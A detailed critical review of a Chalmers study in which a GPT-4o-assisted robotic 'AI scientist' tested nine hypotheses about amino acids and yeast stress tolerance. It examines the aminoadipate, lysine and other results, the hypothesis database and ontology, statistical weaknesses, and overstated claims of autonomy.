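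Whether aminoadipate helps acid-treated cells depends on how toxic it is alone. In the group's model, each mM of supplement changes the logarithm of growth in an acid-treated culture by β₂ + β₃, where β₂ is the supplement's own effect and β₃ is the interaction. The culture benefits only if this sum is positive. Since β₃ is ln(1.07), or about 0.068, aminoadipate alone would have to reduce growth by less than 6.5% per mM, which compounds to 29% at 5 mM or 49% at 10 mM. The main text of the paper does not quantify aminoadipate's own effect. If "highly toxic" means a loss of more than 6.5% per mM, the cells would have been better off without it.

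The measurement can also create a false interaction. A culture that does not grow still has an AUC above zero, because the starting cells make the liquid slightly cloudy. If that minimum were 1.5 in the example, the combined culture could not fall to the expected 0.8. The model would give an interaction of 1.5 / 0.8, or about +6.5% per mM, even though the aminoadipate had not protected the cells.

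Acidity is another possible explanation, since aminoadipate is an acidic amino acid like glutamate. In its free form, 10 mM would lower the pH of plain water to about 3.3, which could be part of why it is toxic alone. But a 10 mM formic acid solution is already more acidic, at about pH 2.9, and adding the aminoadipate would raise this slightly, to about 3.0. Aminoadipate's own acidity would therefore add no harm in the combined culture, giving a positive interaction. The sodium salt would raise the pH much further, protecting the cells by leaving less of the formic acid intact. Proline is nearly neutral, so using it as a control cannot rule out either explanation. Another acidic amino acid, such as aspartate, would be a better control.

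A repeat of the experiment should use lower doses, so that neither substance comes close to stopping growth, and should test several concentrations of each at a constant pH. If cultures in formic acid grew more with some dose of aminoadipate than without it, that would be a rescue in the ordinary sense.

### Aminoadipate inside the cells

According to the summary table, the level of aminoadipate inside the cells, which the hypothesis is about, fell when the robots added aminoadipate to the medium. The table shows a decrease for none of the other eight hypotheses. Brunnsåker and colleagues do not discuss this decrease. Their list of hypotheses for which the supplement failed to accumulate includes the second, third and fourth but not this one.

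Several things could explain the low aminoadipate reading. Cells that receive aminoadipate may turn it into lysine, which inhibits the first enzyme of the pathway, so the cells make less aminoadipate of their own. If they had used up most of the supplement within 20 hours, they could have ended with less than usual. Aminoadipate's toxicity could also have distorted the measurement, because the correction for cell numbers works only if most metabolites stay roughly constant per cell. Or the entry may be a mistake, like the one in the glutamate row.

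If the entry is correct, the experiment supports the prediction about adding aminoadipate, but not the explanation behind it. Brunnsåker and colleagues were more cautious about a similar case, in which glutamate made spermine more harmful but did not accumulate. They called those data only "partially consistent" with the hypothesis.

The decrease also fits poorly with the regression that suggested the experiment. That regression presumably linked higher aminoadipate to better growth in formic acid, but the supplement apparently lowered aminoadipate and growth still matched the prediction. The decrease and the regression could be compatible, since the accumulation check compared only cultures without the acid. Measuring aminoadipate in the acid-treated cultures, ideally several times during the 20 hours, would show whether they are.

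Deletion strains could help identify how aminoadipate protects yeast from formic acid. Yeast without *LYS2* cannot turn aminoadipate into the next compound in the lysine pathway, so it would need added lysine to grow. If aminoadipate still protected these cells, the effect would not depend on making lysine or any of the later intermediates. If the protection disappeared, one of those products would be a likely cause. A simpler test would be to give lysine to ordinary cells in formic acid.

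### What was known before

Aminoadipate was already known to be toxic to yeast. Ordinary yeast cannot grow with aminoadipate as its main source of nitrogen, probably because it converts the excess into aminoadipate semialdehyde, which is harmful in large amounts. Mutants without a working *LYS2* or *LYS5* gene do not make the semialdehyde and can grow, so yeast geneticists have long used aminoadipate to select them. The Chalmers cultures also had ammonium, so they did not depend on aminoadipate for nitrogen, but the semialdehyde could still have harmed them.

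Brunnsåker and colleagues write that they are the first to demonstrate that aminoadipate "confers resistance to formic acid stress". That claim is stronger than the "partial rescue" in their abstract, and the saturation problem makes it hard to justify. Brunnsåker's thesis makes the weaker claim of "an association". The abstract of *Self-driven Biological Discovery through Automated Hypothesis Generation and Experimental Validation*, the earlier version of the paper, calls the refinement a proof of concept and does not mention aminoadipate.

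Glutamate's role was already in the literature. Brunnsåker and colleagues cite a 2022 metabolomics study by Zeng, Si and colleagues of how yeast responds to and tolerates formic acid. The rule search could not use such work because it relied on screens of mutants. A literature search before the experiment might have raised doubts about the prediction.

Even if aminoadipate protects yeast, a manufacturer is unlikely to add a toxic amino acid to its fermentation tanks. The result would be more useful as a clue to which genes to modify. A strain that handled aminoadipate or lysine differently might tolerate formic acid better without any supplement.

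### A database of hypotheses

The system stores its hypotheses, plans and results in a graph database, which records facts as links between things instead of as rows in a table. The database builds on Genesis-DB, a database for automated laboratories that King's group published in 2023. It contains the measurements, the results of failed predictions, and every GPT-4o prompt and response.

Software can match a hypothesis with an experiment only if both use the same terms. *LLM-retrieval based scientific knowledge grounding* (Reder, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biologist who writes "yeast" but means *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*. A human reader can usually work this out, but a laboratory robot doesn't understand what it is handling. An ontology addresses the problem by defining a set of terms and the relations between them.

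The Ascomycete Phenotype Ontology, which supplied the terms for many of the original yeast facts, cannot express a hypothesis about what happens when cells contain more proline. Such a hypothesis doesn't involve a mutant, but every statement in the ontology is about a type of mutant, and "increased" always means increased compared with unmodified yeast.

The group therefore added the concept of an organism state, which, as Gower explains, can combine any number of traits and genetic changes. The traits in one state can be higher or lower than those in a reference state. A hypothesis then consists of two states and the claim that one implies the other. In simplified notation, the hypothesis about proline and formic acid would be:

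```
state_1     has_observable         trait_1
trait_1     accumulation_of        proline
trait_1     increased_compared_to  reference_1

state_2     has_observable         trait_2
trait_2     resistance_to          formic_acid
trait_2     decreased_compared_to  reference_2

state_1     implies                state_2
```

The names of the chemicals come from ChEBI, and separate ontologies supply terms for the experimental plan and for the growth and metabolomics data.

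The group writes these statements in a description logic, a formal language for defining classes and the relations between them. Description logics are less expressive than first-order logic, but they let software determine in a finite number of steps whether one statement follows from others, which is impossible in general for first-order logic. For example, the software can infer that a state with decreased resistance to formic acid is also a state with decreased resistance to a chemical.

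Brunnsåker and colleagues use the statistical analysis of each experiment, not the logic, to determine whether a hypothesis is true. They call their extension "pragmatic" and did not formally evaluate how much of biology it can express. Gower describes the ontology as a draft. A new type of hypothesis or experiment would need new files to translate the data into the ontology's terms and new queries to search the data.

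A database like this should in principle prevent confusion like that over the control in the glutamate experiment, because the stored plan has to identify the compound the robot added. The group has published its data and code. The paper's inconsistencies are all in its prose, captions and summary table.

Published hypotheses could eventually go into such a database too. Reder and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4o as the Chalmers system to extract the main hypothesis from each of 15 yeast papers. The model then picked out 123 terms from these hypotheses and matched each one to an entry in an existing ontology by writing a search phrase and choosing from the five closest results. Three scientists compared the extracted hypotheses with human-written versions, and Reder and colleagues report close agreement. But only nine of the 123 terms named small molecules, so the test covered few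 of the terms that a hypothesis about amino acids and stressors would need.

### Proline and formic acid

The proline hypothesis came from the same rule as the one about glutamate. The rule's coefficient for proline was also positive, so extra proline should make formic acid more harmful. Before planning an experiment, the software searched the database for relevant results using SPARQL, a query language for graph databases. It begins with an ASK query, which returns only true or false. With simplified names, this would look something like:

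```
ASK {
    ?experiment  supplement  proline .
    ?experiment  stressor    formic_acid .
}
```

The question mark indicates a variable, so the query returns true if any experiment in the database used both compounds. A second query, SELECT, then retrieves the data. If the first query returns false, the system plans a new experiment.

Here the answer was true because proline had been the control in the aminoadipate experiment. Resistance to formic acid did not decrease when the medium contained proline. Brunnsåker and colleagues conclude that this result is inconsistent with the hypothesis and that the system can give the hypothesis a lower priority without running a new experiment.

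Lowering the priority is reasonable, but the data do not refute the hypothesis. The summary table lists the change in proline inside the cells as inconclusive, so the experiment may not have created the condition the hypothesis describes. Gower writes only that the stored data "partially answer" the question.

The aminoadipate experiment was also poorly suited to detecting the predicted effect, because formic acid alone had already reduced growth so severely that proline could reduce it little further. If the AUC of a culture in formic acid is 2 and the lowest possible value is 1.5, even a supplement that stopped growth completely could lower the AUC by only 25%. A test with less acid would have been fairer.

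The same plate also lacked a suitable control for proline. Its only other supplement was aminoadipate, which is toxic and which the system expected to have an effect. An experiment designed mainly to test proline would have included an amino acid with no predicted effect, and probably a second dose of proline.

The database contained other evidence against the hypothesis. The glutamate prediction had come from the same rule and failed, which should arguably lower confidence in the rule's other predictions. But as Brunnsåker points out in his thesis, the system does not explicitly update its models in response to results. Although the ASK query can find an earlier experiment with the same compounds, a failed prediction does not change the ranking of related hypotheses.

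This kind of reuse would probably be rare under the group's usual procedure, because a rule doesn't produce a hypothesis about the amino acid used as its control. Control data can therefore match a hypothesis only if a different rule about the same stressor produced it. Proline was an exception because the aminoadipate hypothesis did not come from the original regression.

The database was also still small. The seven stressors and sixteen amino acids make 112 possible pairs, and the eight plates covered 15 of them. Each new plate normally adds two pairs, one for the supplement and one for the control.

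## Four predictions that failed: acetic acid, sucrose, lithium and lactic acid

The remaining four first-round predictions also failed. Glutamine was predicted to protect the yeast from acetic acid but made the acid more harmful, as did the control. Lysine protected the cells against concentrated sucrose, though it was predicted to make the sucrose more harmful. Arginine gave little protection against lithium, and proline gave little against lactic acid.

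| Supplement and stressor | Predicted effect | Interaction of the supplement | Interaction of the control | Supplement inside the cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glutamine, acetic acid | Protects | −36% at 10 mM | Leucine, −36.9% at 10 mM | Conflicting reports |
| Lysine, 30% sucrose | Makes it more harmful | +135% at 10 mM | Valine, +22.5% at 10 mM | Increased |
| Arginine, 100 mM lithium chloride | Protects | Little | Alanine, −15.9% at 5 mM | Increased |
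| Proline, lactic acid | Protects | Little | Alanine, −38.6% at 20 mM (possibly not an interaction) | Increased |

The figures for glutamine and lysine come from the published effects of −4.3% and +8.9% per mM, compounded over 10 mM.

### Glutamine and acetic acid

Acetic acid harms yeast much as formic acid does, by entering the cells intact and acidifying them. Strains less resistant to it tended to contain less glutamine, so the system tested whether extra glutamine protects normal cells. Instead, Brunnsåker and colleagues found "strong synergistic inhibition" from glutamine and acetic acid together (p < 0.05). Leucine had almost the same effect at the same dose (p < 0.01). Leucine has one nitrogen atom per molecule and glutamine has two, so leucine would appear even more harmful if the two were compared at equal nitrogen.

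Acidity, which might explain the formic acid result, probably doesn't explain this one, because glutamine and leucine are both nearly neutral in water. The harm may come from taking up amino acids in general. Yeast's transport proteins usually bring in a proton along with an amino acid, which would add to the acid load of a cell already under acid stress. But two amino acids are too few to establish a general effect. Glutamine and leucine both activate TORC1, for example, so they could share a mechanism that most other amino acids lack.

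The paper contradicts itself on whether glutamine accumulated. According to the results section, it did not increase significantly, and the discussion lists it among the supplements that failed to accumulate, but the summary table records an increase. If the table is right, the experiment counts against the idea that a surplus of glutamine protects yeast from acetic acid. If the text is right, the prediction failed because adding glutamine to the medium did not produce a surplus in the cells.

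Brunnsåker and colleagues accept the second reading and suggest that a product of glutamine made the cells less resistant. This would explain leucine's effect only if the two amino acids share a product. Glutamate could be that product, since yeast can make it from glutamine and also produces it when breaking down leucine.

### Osmotic stress and lysine

Water crosses a cell membrane towards the side with more dissolved material. In concentrated sugar, yeast cells therefore lose water and shrink, which biologists call hyperosmotic stress. A 30% sucrose solution contains 300 grams per litre, or about 0.88 moles. Its approximate osmotic pressure at 30°C is

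π = cRT ≈ 0.88 × 0.0821 × 303 ≈ 22 atmospheres

where c is the concentration, R the gas constant and T the temperature in kelvin.

Yeast responds through a chain of signalling proteins that includes the kinase Hog1. As *Genomic Insights Into Sugar Adaptation in an Extremophile Yeast Zygosaccharomyces rouxii* explains, this makes the cells produce and retain more glycerol. The glycerol raises the amount of dissolved material inside the cell, so water flows back in. Brewer's yeast copes moderately well, but a sugar concentration of 60% inhibits its growth. *Z. rouxii*, a yeast that lives in concentrated apple juice, can survive in 75% glucose.

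The lysine hypothesis came from a rule that strains with decreased resistance to 30% sucrose tended to contain more lysine, so extra lysine should have made sucrose more harmful. In the experiment, yeast given both grew more than twice as much as the separate effects of lysine and sucrose would predict (p < 0.001). Valine gave much less protection (p < 0.05). Even if its effect compounded up to 20 mM, which would contain as much nitrogen as 10 mM lysine, it would reach only +50%.

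Cells given the highest dose also contained more lysine (p < 0.05), so the supplement did reach them. Since growth also changed strongly in the wrong direction, this is a much clearer failure than the one with glutamine. The mistake must lie in the step from the mutants to normal cells.

Other biologists had already found that lysine protects yeast against several kinds of stress. *Enhancement of lysine biosynthesis confers high-temperature stress tolerance to Escherichia coli cells* lists freezing, dehydration and oxidative stress. Of these, dehydration is the closest to the stress in the sucrose experiment, and *Chromosome-condensed G1 phase yeast cells are tolerant to desiccation stress* notes that drying can cause osmotic and oxidative stress.

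The best-developed explanation comes from Markus Ralser's group, which discovered in 2019 what it calls lysine harvesting. The Francis Crick Institute's *Metabolic reprogramming through lysine harvesting strengthens microbial stress defences* connects it to the cell's need for NADPH, a molecule that supplies electrons for building other molecules and for antioxidant defences. A yeast cell uses two molecules of NADPH in the last part of the pathway that makes lysine, and two more if it has to make the pathway's two glutamates from ammonium. A cell that takes up lysine from outside can instead use that NADPH to maintain glutathione, which protects against oxidative damage. *A stress-coping strategy for yeast cells* (Nielsen, 2019), a commentary on the discovery, concludes that lysine uptake makes yeast more tolerant of stress.

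Lysine harvesting could also explain why the mutant data led to a prediction in the wrong direction. Mülleder and colleagues grew their strains without amino acids, so every cell had to make its own lysine. A mutant with a lot of lysine may have used a lot of NADPH to make it, whereas a normal cell that took up a lot of lysine from the medium has saved some. The two cells could therefore contain the same amount of lysine but differ in how well they cope with stress. Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest that fluxomics, which measures the rates of a cell's reactions, could help with such problems, although the resulting hypotheses might be harder to interpret.

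Other explanations are possible. Brunnsåker and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Erasmus, van der Merwe and van Vuuren for the finding that genes related to lysine become less active under high sugar. If the cells then make less lysine than they need, the supplement could make up the shortage. A large store of lysine would also help hold water in the cell, much as glycerol does.

Sucrose complicates the experiment because it is also a food. Yeast splits it outside the cell into glucose and fructose, turning one dissolved molecule into two, so the osmotic stress can increase over the 20 hours. Repeating the experiment with sorbitol, which yeast hardly consumes, would show whether lysine protects against osmotic stress itself. A strain that cannot make lysine would be a good test of the NADPH explanation because it has no lysine production to switch off. Once it had enough lysine to grow, extra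 lysine should not save any NADPH.

### Is the lysine effect a discovery?

Brunnsåker and colleagues present the lysine result as an example of the system finding a significant interaction even when the prediction was wrong. They write that "direct functional links remain sparse" between lysine and this kind of stress, but do not cite the work on lysine harvesting. That work came from the laboratory that supplied their yeast strains, and Ralser was also an author of the amino acid study behind the 1,933 hypotheses.

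Protection against 30% sucrose may still be a new observation, and an effect can be worth reporting even if no one predicted it. At 10 mM, lysine changed growth by a larger factor than glutamate did with spermine. The paper's abstract mentions the spermine result but not the lysine one.

However, counting the unexpected increase in growth with lysine as a success is risky. A decrease would also have counted as one, because it would have confirmed the hypothesis, and a prediction that leads to a success either way has not been tested very severely. The lysine effect is better treated as a new hypothesis that needs its own experiment.

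The system did this with aminoadipate but not with lysine. The design of the group's earlier experiment on inositol and salt is suitable, since salt also causes osmotic stress. As Brunnsåker describes, the robots grew yeast at three levels of inositol and three levels of salt, including none, and higher doses of inositol protected the cells more. A similar grid for lysine and sucrose would show whether the protection grows steadily or levels off.

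Credit for the finding is harder to assign. The software chose lysine and sucrose, the robots measured the effect, and the statistical analysis identified it as specific. People recognised that the result was interesting and looked for an explanation in the literature. But the reason for choosing the pair was wrong, and a robot testing every combination of the sixteen amino acids and seven stressors would have found the same effect without a hypothesis.

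*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes automating the research process from "genuine conceptual discovery". The lysine result belongs to the first category because the system produced a useful observation, but the most promising concept for explaining it came from human biologists seven years earlier.

The practical value is also uncertain. Yeast that tolerates sugar better would be useful in sweet dough, but *Global expression studies in baker's yeast reveal target genes* reports that commercial yeast in such dough changes its gene activity in roughly the opposite way to laboratory strains under osmotic stress. Commercial strains also often have three or four copies of the genome, and bakers start with starved cells. A baker would therefore have to test lysine in dough.

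### Arginine and lithium

The lithium hypothesis, the worked example earlier, predicted that arginine would protect yeast in 100 mM lithium chloride. Lithium alone reduced AUC by 84.6% (p < 0.001). Arginine accumulated in the cells at the higher dose (p < 0.05) but had little effect on their resistance to lithium.

This counts against the claim that a surplus of arginine protects normal yeast from lithium. But the original hypothesis was about a shortage of arginine, which the alanine control happened to create. Alanine reduced the arginine inside the cells (p < 0.05) and made lithium more harmful (p < 0.05), as that hypothesis would predict. The effect was small. Assuming alanine does not affect growth by itself, it reduced the growth of lithium-treated yeast from about 15% of normal to 13%.

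Alanine may have harmed the cells for a different reason. According to *Yeasts Inhabiting Extreme Environments and Their Biotechnological Applications*, a build-up of alanine represses three genes of the GABA shunt, a pathway that supplies NADPH, and makes yeast less tolerant of heat. If the same happens under other kinds of stress, alanine is a poor control for these experiments. Researchers could better test the effect of an arginine shortage with a strain whose arginine production they can turn down.

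The lithium dose may also have been too high. It came from the rule, which drew on an earlier screen of deletion strains. *Genome-wide search for candidate genes for yeast robustness improvement against formic acid* describes an example of this kind of screen. The researchers exposed about 5,000 deletion strains to 60, 70 or 80 mM formic acid at pH 4.5, compared their growth with that of the parent strain, and identified 172 genes whose loss made yeast more sensitive to the acid.

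A screen like this works best at a dose the parent strain tolerates fairly well, since otherwise the sensitive mutants would not stand out. In the Chalmers medium, the lithium dose cut the growth of a nearly normal strain to 15% of its usual level. The rule specified the concentration but not the medium, which can change how toxic that concentration is.

A positive control would have shown whether the experiment could detect protection. Methionine would be a natural choice, because lithium inhibits an enzyme that yeast needs to make it, and in earlier experiments added methionine improved growth in lithium. If methionine had helped on the same plate, arginine's failure to help would be more convincing.

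### Proline and lactic acid

Strains with increased resistance to lactic acid tended to contain more proline, so the system predicted that extra proline would protect normal cells. This was reasonable given what was already known. *Carbohydrate, glutathione, and polyamine metabolism are central to Aspergillus flavus oxidative stress* notes that proline helps fungi and plants tolerate osmotic stress, drought and oxidative stress, though its list does not include acid stress.

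Proline had little effect on the outcome. According to the summary table, it accumulated inside the cells, so a failed supplement cannot explain the result. Nor can the difference between a shortage and a surplus, because the system did not have to reverse this hypothesis. The most likely weak point is again the inference from mutants to normal cells. For example, a deletion might make a strain resistant by keeping lactic acid out and raise its proline as a side effect.

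It is hard to tell how strong this evidence is. The main text gives neither the dose of lactic acid nor the damage it did, so there may have been little harm for proline to relieve. "Minimal effect" is also hard to interpret without a confidence interval. An interval from −5% to +5% would practically rule out useful protection, but one from −40% to +40% would not.

Alanine, the control, had an effect of −38.6% at 20 mM (p < 0.001). Brunnsåker and colleagues write that both amino acids "affected growth dynamics moderately", so the figure may be either alanine's interaction with lactic acid or its effect on growth alone. The dose was also unusually high. If each added millimolar had the same proportional effect, the figure would be about −22% at 10 mM, smaller than leucine's effect with acetic acid.

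### Learning from failed predictions

Brunnsåker and colleagues store every outcome, including refuted hypotheses, for later research and comparisons between studies. They also do this to save money, since experiments remain expensive even when robots run them. Gower prefers to answer a question from the database when the data are already there. The lysine plate might already provide a first test of the NADPH explanation, if the mass spectrometer detected glutathione.

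Failures also reveal which assumptions need work, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a prediction depends on three independent assumptions, each with an 80% chance of being true: the pattern among the mutants reflects a cause, the cause also operates in normal cells, and the supplement accumulates. If the prediction fails whenever at least one assumption is false, the chance of failure is

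1 − 0.8³ = 0.488

After a failure, the probability that the pattern did not reflect a cause rises from 20% to 0.2 / (1 − 0.8³), or 41%. If metabolomics then shows that the supplement accumulated, only two assumptions remain in doubt, and the probability rises to 0.2 / (1 − 0.8²), or 56%. The system could use such a result to lower its confidence in other hypotheses from the same rule.

In Gower's view of science, failed predictions are as useful as successful ones. He argues that an AI scientist should work by active learning, in which a program chooses the examples it most needs to learn from. An experiment then supplies the correct answer for one example, and the program improves its model whether or not its prediction was right.

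The Chalmers system collects these answers but does not yet learn from them in this way. Brunnsåker writes that a truly closed loop would have to learn from failure "to a much larger extent", and he considers this one of the hardest problems in automating science. *Genesis* argues that AI systems are already better than humans at refining biological models and designing efficient experiments to test them, but for these four failures that work was left to people.

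## How far the experiments support the claims

Brunnsåker and colleagues make specific claims about yeast, for example that arginine makes caffeine more harmful, and a general claim that their system can make discoveries. The nine results reasonably support some of the claims about yeast. The general claim has much less support, because guesses might have done just as well as the predictions and the study didn't compare the system with any other way of choosing experiments.

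### The nine hypotheses compared

The paper's summary table applies three criteria to each hypothesis. The supplement should accumulate in the cells, the stressor should become more or less harmful as predicted, and the negative control should not do the same. This version corrects the swapped signs for glutamate and formic acid:

| Supplement and stressor | Accumulated in the cells | Growth changed as predicted | Specific to the supplement |
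|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine, caffeine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Glutamate, spermine | Inconclusive | Yes | Yes |
| Glutamate, formic acid | Inconclusive | No, the opposite | No |
| Glutamine, acetic acid | Conflicting reports | No, the opposite | No |
| Lysine, sucrose | Yes | No, the opposite | Yes |
| Arginine, lithium | Yes | No clear effect | No |
| Proline, lactic acid | Yes | No clear effect | No |
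| Aminoadipate, formic acid | No, it fell | Yes | Yes |
| Proline, formic acid | Inconclusive | No clear effect | No |

Growth changed as predicted in three cases, but only arginine with caffeine meets all three criteria, and even this depends on what "specific" means. Brunnsåker and colleagues' definition of "implies" includes an optional condition that the negative control should not produce the predicted outcome. Alanine, the negative control, did produce it, making caffeine significantly more harmful. If the condition is taken literally, the caffeine hypothesis fails and none of the nine hypotheses meets all three criteria. Arginine's effect was about twice as large as alanine's, so it is reasonable to call it specific, but the paper gives no threshold for how much larger an effect has to be.

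The first two criteria are more informative together. Every hypothesis is about the amount of a compound inside the cells, so the fairest tests are those in which the supplement accumulated. The supplement clearly accumulated in four experiments, and the growth prediction held in one of them. If glutamine accumulated too, the prediction held in one of five. The other two successful predictions were for spermine and aminoadipate, which did not clearly accumulate. Those effects may be real, but they probably need a different explanation from the one that led to the experiment.

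### Were the predictions better than chance?

In six of the nine cases, the supplement clearly changed how harmful the stressor was. The change was in the predicted direction in three of these cases and in the opposite direction in the other three. Random guessing would also be expected to get three right, as would always predicting that the supplement would make the stressor more harmful.

The method that generated the 1,933 hypotheses has a slightly worse score, because the aminoadipate prediction came from a separate regression on the formic acid data. Without that prediction, two of the five predictions with a clear outcome were right.

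With so few results, the system could still be much better than a coin. Suppose that it really predicts the direction correctly 80% of the time. The chance that it would get at most three out of six right is

Σₖ₌₀³ C(6, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2⁶⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.10

so a good system would do this badly about one time in ten. The 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy runs from about 12% to 88%, which includes both a useless method and an excellent one.

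A larger study could measure the accuracy more precisely. The group would need about 47 experiments with a clear effect to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 70% accuracy from 50%. If two thirds of experiments continued to show a clear effect, that would take about 70 plates.

### Interactions were common

The negative controls provide a rough baseline, though the group did not intend them to. For the first seven experiments, the software chose each supplement because the regression had linked it strongly to the stressor, and each control because the regression had found no link. If the regression were good at finding amino acids that interact with a stressor, the supplements should have had an effect much more often than the controls.

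The supplements did not change the effects of the stressors more consistently than the controls did. The supplement significantly changed the stressor's effect in five of the seven experiments, and the control did so in six or possibly all seven. At the full dose, the supplement had the larger effect in three experiments, while the control's effect was about as large or larger in the other four. Acidity may explain the control's very large effect in the formic acid experiment, but leaving that experiment out still gives a tie, with three experiments each way.

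A researcher who picked amino acids and stressors at random might also have found several interactions, some of them new to the literature, and this affects how much credit the system deserves for finding them. Amino acids can feed the cells, alter the acidity of the medium and compete with other molecules for entry into the cells, so it is not surprising that many of them change the effect of a stressor. With about ten cultures per condition, even modest changes can be statistically significant.

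The hypotheses would be more useful if they reliably predicted the direction of an effect or identified unusually large effects. They predicted the direction correctly half the time, and the largest interaction was in a control.

### The missing comparisons

The group could test a random sample of the 112 possible pairs of stressor and amino acid on the same robots and count how many show a specific effect. If the system's chosen pairs showed one more often than the random pairs, the rule search and regression would have helped it choose.

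A second comparison would be with a language model working alone. GPT-4o designed the experiments but did not choose the hypotheses, so the study cannot show whether the logical rules worked better than asking GPT-4o for promising pairs. GPT-4o could well have drawn on relevant biology that the rules left out. For example, Erasmus and colleagues had linked lysine-related genes to sugar stress in 2003, and Zeng and colleagues had reported glutamate's role in formic acid tolerance in 2022. A third comparison would be with yeast biologists working from their own knowledge.

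In *Towards AI scientists that learn from the lab*, Owkin, a company that applies AI to biology, makes some of these comparisons. It tested an AI agent that chooses which genes to perturb in order to change a particular feature of cells. One version of the agent receives only a description of the feature and a list of genes. A second also receives a record of which genes it has already tested and whether they worked. A third receives measurements of how perturbing some of those genes changed the cells, and keeps a register of its hypotheses as evidence comes in. Owkin also compared the agent with two methods that do not use a language model. A design like this can separate the effect of the agent's prior knowledge from the effect of the laboratory results.

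The Chalmers group could make a rough comparison without new experiments. It measured 16 interactions on the eight plates, one for each supplement and one for each control. It could ask yeast biologists who have not read the paper to predict the direction of each interaction, and do the same with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is older than the first preprint. Sixteen results are too few for a firm conclusion, but they would show whether the directions were easy to guess.

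Without such comparisons, the main contribution is the design of the system. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* reaches a similar conclusion about two other biomedical agents, Medea and Biomni, whose contributions it calls "architectural and methodological". It also describes BixBench, a test with 205 open-answer questions about analysing biological data. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only about 15% to 21% on it. Newer models are far more capable, so GPT-4o's weaknesses are a poor guide to what the same design could achieve now.

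Brunnsåker is also more cautious in the limitations chapter of his thesis than in its summary of the yeast study. He writes there that the thesis's individual studies demonstrate "technical feasibility and proof of concept", and that their methods limit how broadly they apply. A rule search has to exclude many possible patterns to finish in a reasonable time, which may remove complex patterns that matter. The studies also rely heavily on metabolomics, which can miss changes in gene activity, proteins or the phosphate groups attached to proteins. The proposed explanation for the caffeine result involves such changes, in signalling through TORC1, so more metabolomics would probably not be enough to confirm it.

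### Many tests and few repeats

The more effects a study tests, the more likely it is that at least one will look significant by chance. If none of the 16 interactions were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual threshold of p < 0.05 would be

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%

The group also tested the separate effects of the stressors and supplements, and the changes in metabolites. The group does not mention a correction for multiple tests in the paper's description of the growth statistics.

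The Bonferroni correction, the simplest correction for multiple tests, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05 / 16, or about 0.003. Arginine with caffeine passes, at p < 0.001. Glutamate with spermine, reported as p < 0.01, may or may not pass. Aminoadipate with formic acid probably fails, because Brunnsåker and colleagues report it only as p < 0.05. Saturation might also explain this last result, so there are two reasons to be cautious about it.

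Twelve or 13 of the 16 interactions were significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one, so multiple testing cannot explain the results as a whole. Most of the differences between the cultures on each plate are therefore real, although something other than the cells' response to the supplement, such as acidity, may have caused some.

A greater problem is that the experiments apparently used only one plate for each hypothesis. Running a second plate on another day would be a better test than reanalysing the data from the first.

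Brunnsåker writes in his thesis that systems like this can become partners in "ensuring reproducibility". The robots' detailed records make an experiment easier to repeat, but the group or another laboratory still has to repeat it. To check the caffeine result, another laboratory would need yeast, caffeine, arginine, alanine, a minimal medium and a plate reader, but not an AI scientist. King's group has done such checks before, in a study published in 2022 that used a robot to test the reproducibility of cancer research.

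### What nine tests say about the other hypotheses

The first seven experiments did not fully follow the group's stated rule of testing the highest-weighted hypothesis for each amino acid. The supply of chemicals and the decision to test only hypotheses about stressors may explain some of the difference, but the main text does not give the full procedure.

The procedure matters because a person who picked the more plausible hypotheses would deserve part of the credit for any success. It would matter more if the group had left out failed experiments, but there is no sign that it did. The paper reports six failed predictions, and the number of samples in the mass spectrometry data matches the eight plates.

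Two of the eight tested hypotheses from the original regression made a correct prediction about growth. This success rate is not a sound estimate for the full list of 1,933, because the tested hypotheses came from near the top of the ranking. If the ranking works, hypotheses further down should succeed less often; otherwise, the weights have little value. Testing some hypotheses with large weights and some with small ones would show whether the ranking works.

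Testing the whole list this way would also be slow. With one 20-hour plate at a time, 1,933 experiments would take

1,933 × 20 hours = 38,660 hours

or about 4.4 years without a break. Many of the hypotheses would also need a different kind of experiment. Brunnsåker and colleagues write that they hope to operate at "unprecedented scale and rigour", but eight plates are a small study by the standards of yeast biology.

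They acknowledge that a larger study would need strict selection "to maximize information gain per run", and suggest methods from decision theory, econometrics and information theory. In information theory, the expected information from a yes-or-no experiment with a probability p of success is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Testing a prediction yields an average of 1 bit of information if success and failure are equally likely, but only 0.47 bits if success is 90% likely. To learn quickly, a system should therefore often test predictions with uncertain outcomes. It would first need realistic probabilities for its hypotheses, which the present weights do not provide.

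### "Autonomous" and "closed loop"

The university's announcement makes stronger claims than the paper. According to its headline, the AI scientist "autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries". Wik quotes Tiukova, one of the paper's authors, as saying the system can "iteratively refine its understanding based on new evidence". Wik does not name any of the discoveries, give the number of hypotheses tested or mention that most of the predictions failed. Euronews reported that the system carries out the full scientific process, including interpreting results, "with minimal human input".

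"Minimal human input" fairly describes how the system runs an experiment, but not how the group interpreted the results. The software calculated and summarised the effects. The biological explanations in the paper's discussion, such as the one about TORC1, appear to be largely the researchers' work, since they report making little use of the mechanisms GPT-4o suggested.

The claim that the AI scientist refines its understanding rests on one example, the step from glutamate to aminoadipate. Brunnsåker describes the autonomy of such systems as "limited", partly because this one does not update its own models after an experiment.

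Whether the Chalmers experiments formed a closed loop depends on the definition. Gower describes closed-loop discovery systems as machines that can make discoveries "independently of human interaction". The Chalmers system does not meet this standard, because a person had to approve every plan and carry some of the plates. Under a looser definition, which requires only that no person chooses the next experiment, the system closed the loop once.

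All seven first-round experiments produced growth and metabolite data that the system could have used to form a new hypothesis. Brunnsåker and colleagues do not explain in the main text why the refinement started from the formic acid experiment rather than, say, the one with lysine and sucrose. If a person chose that starting point, that person also set the question for the refinement, and the software selected only the compound.

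One refinement also cannot show that the system improves with experience. To test that, the group would have to run many rounds and check whether later predictions are more accurate than earlier ones. It could also run a second version of the system without giving it the results, so that any difference between the two would come from learning.

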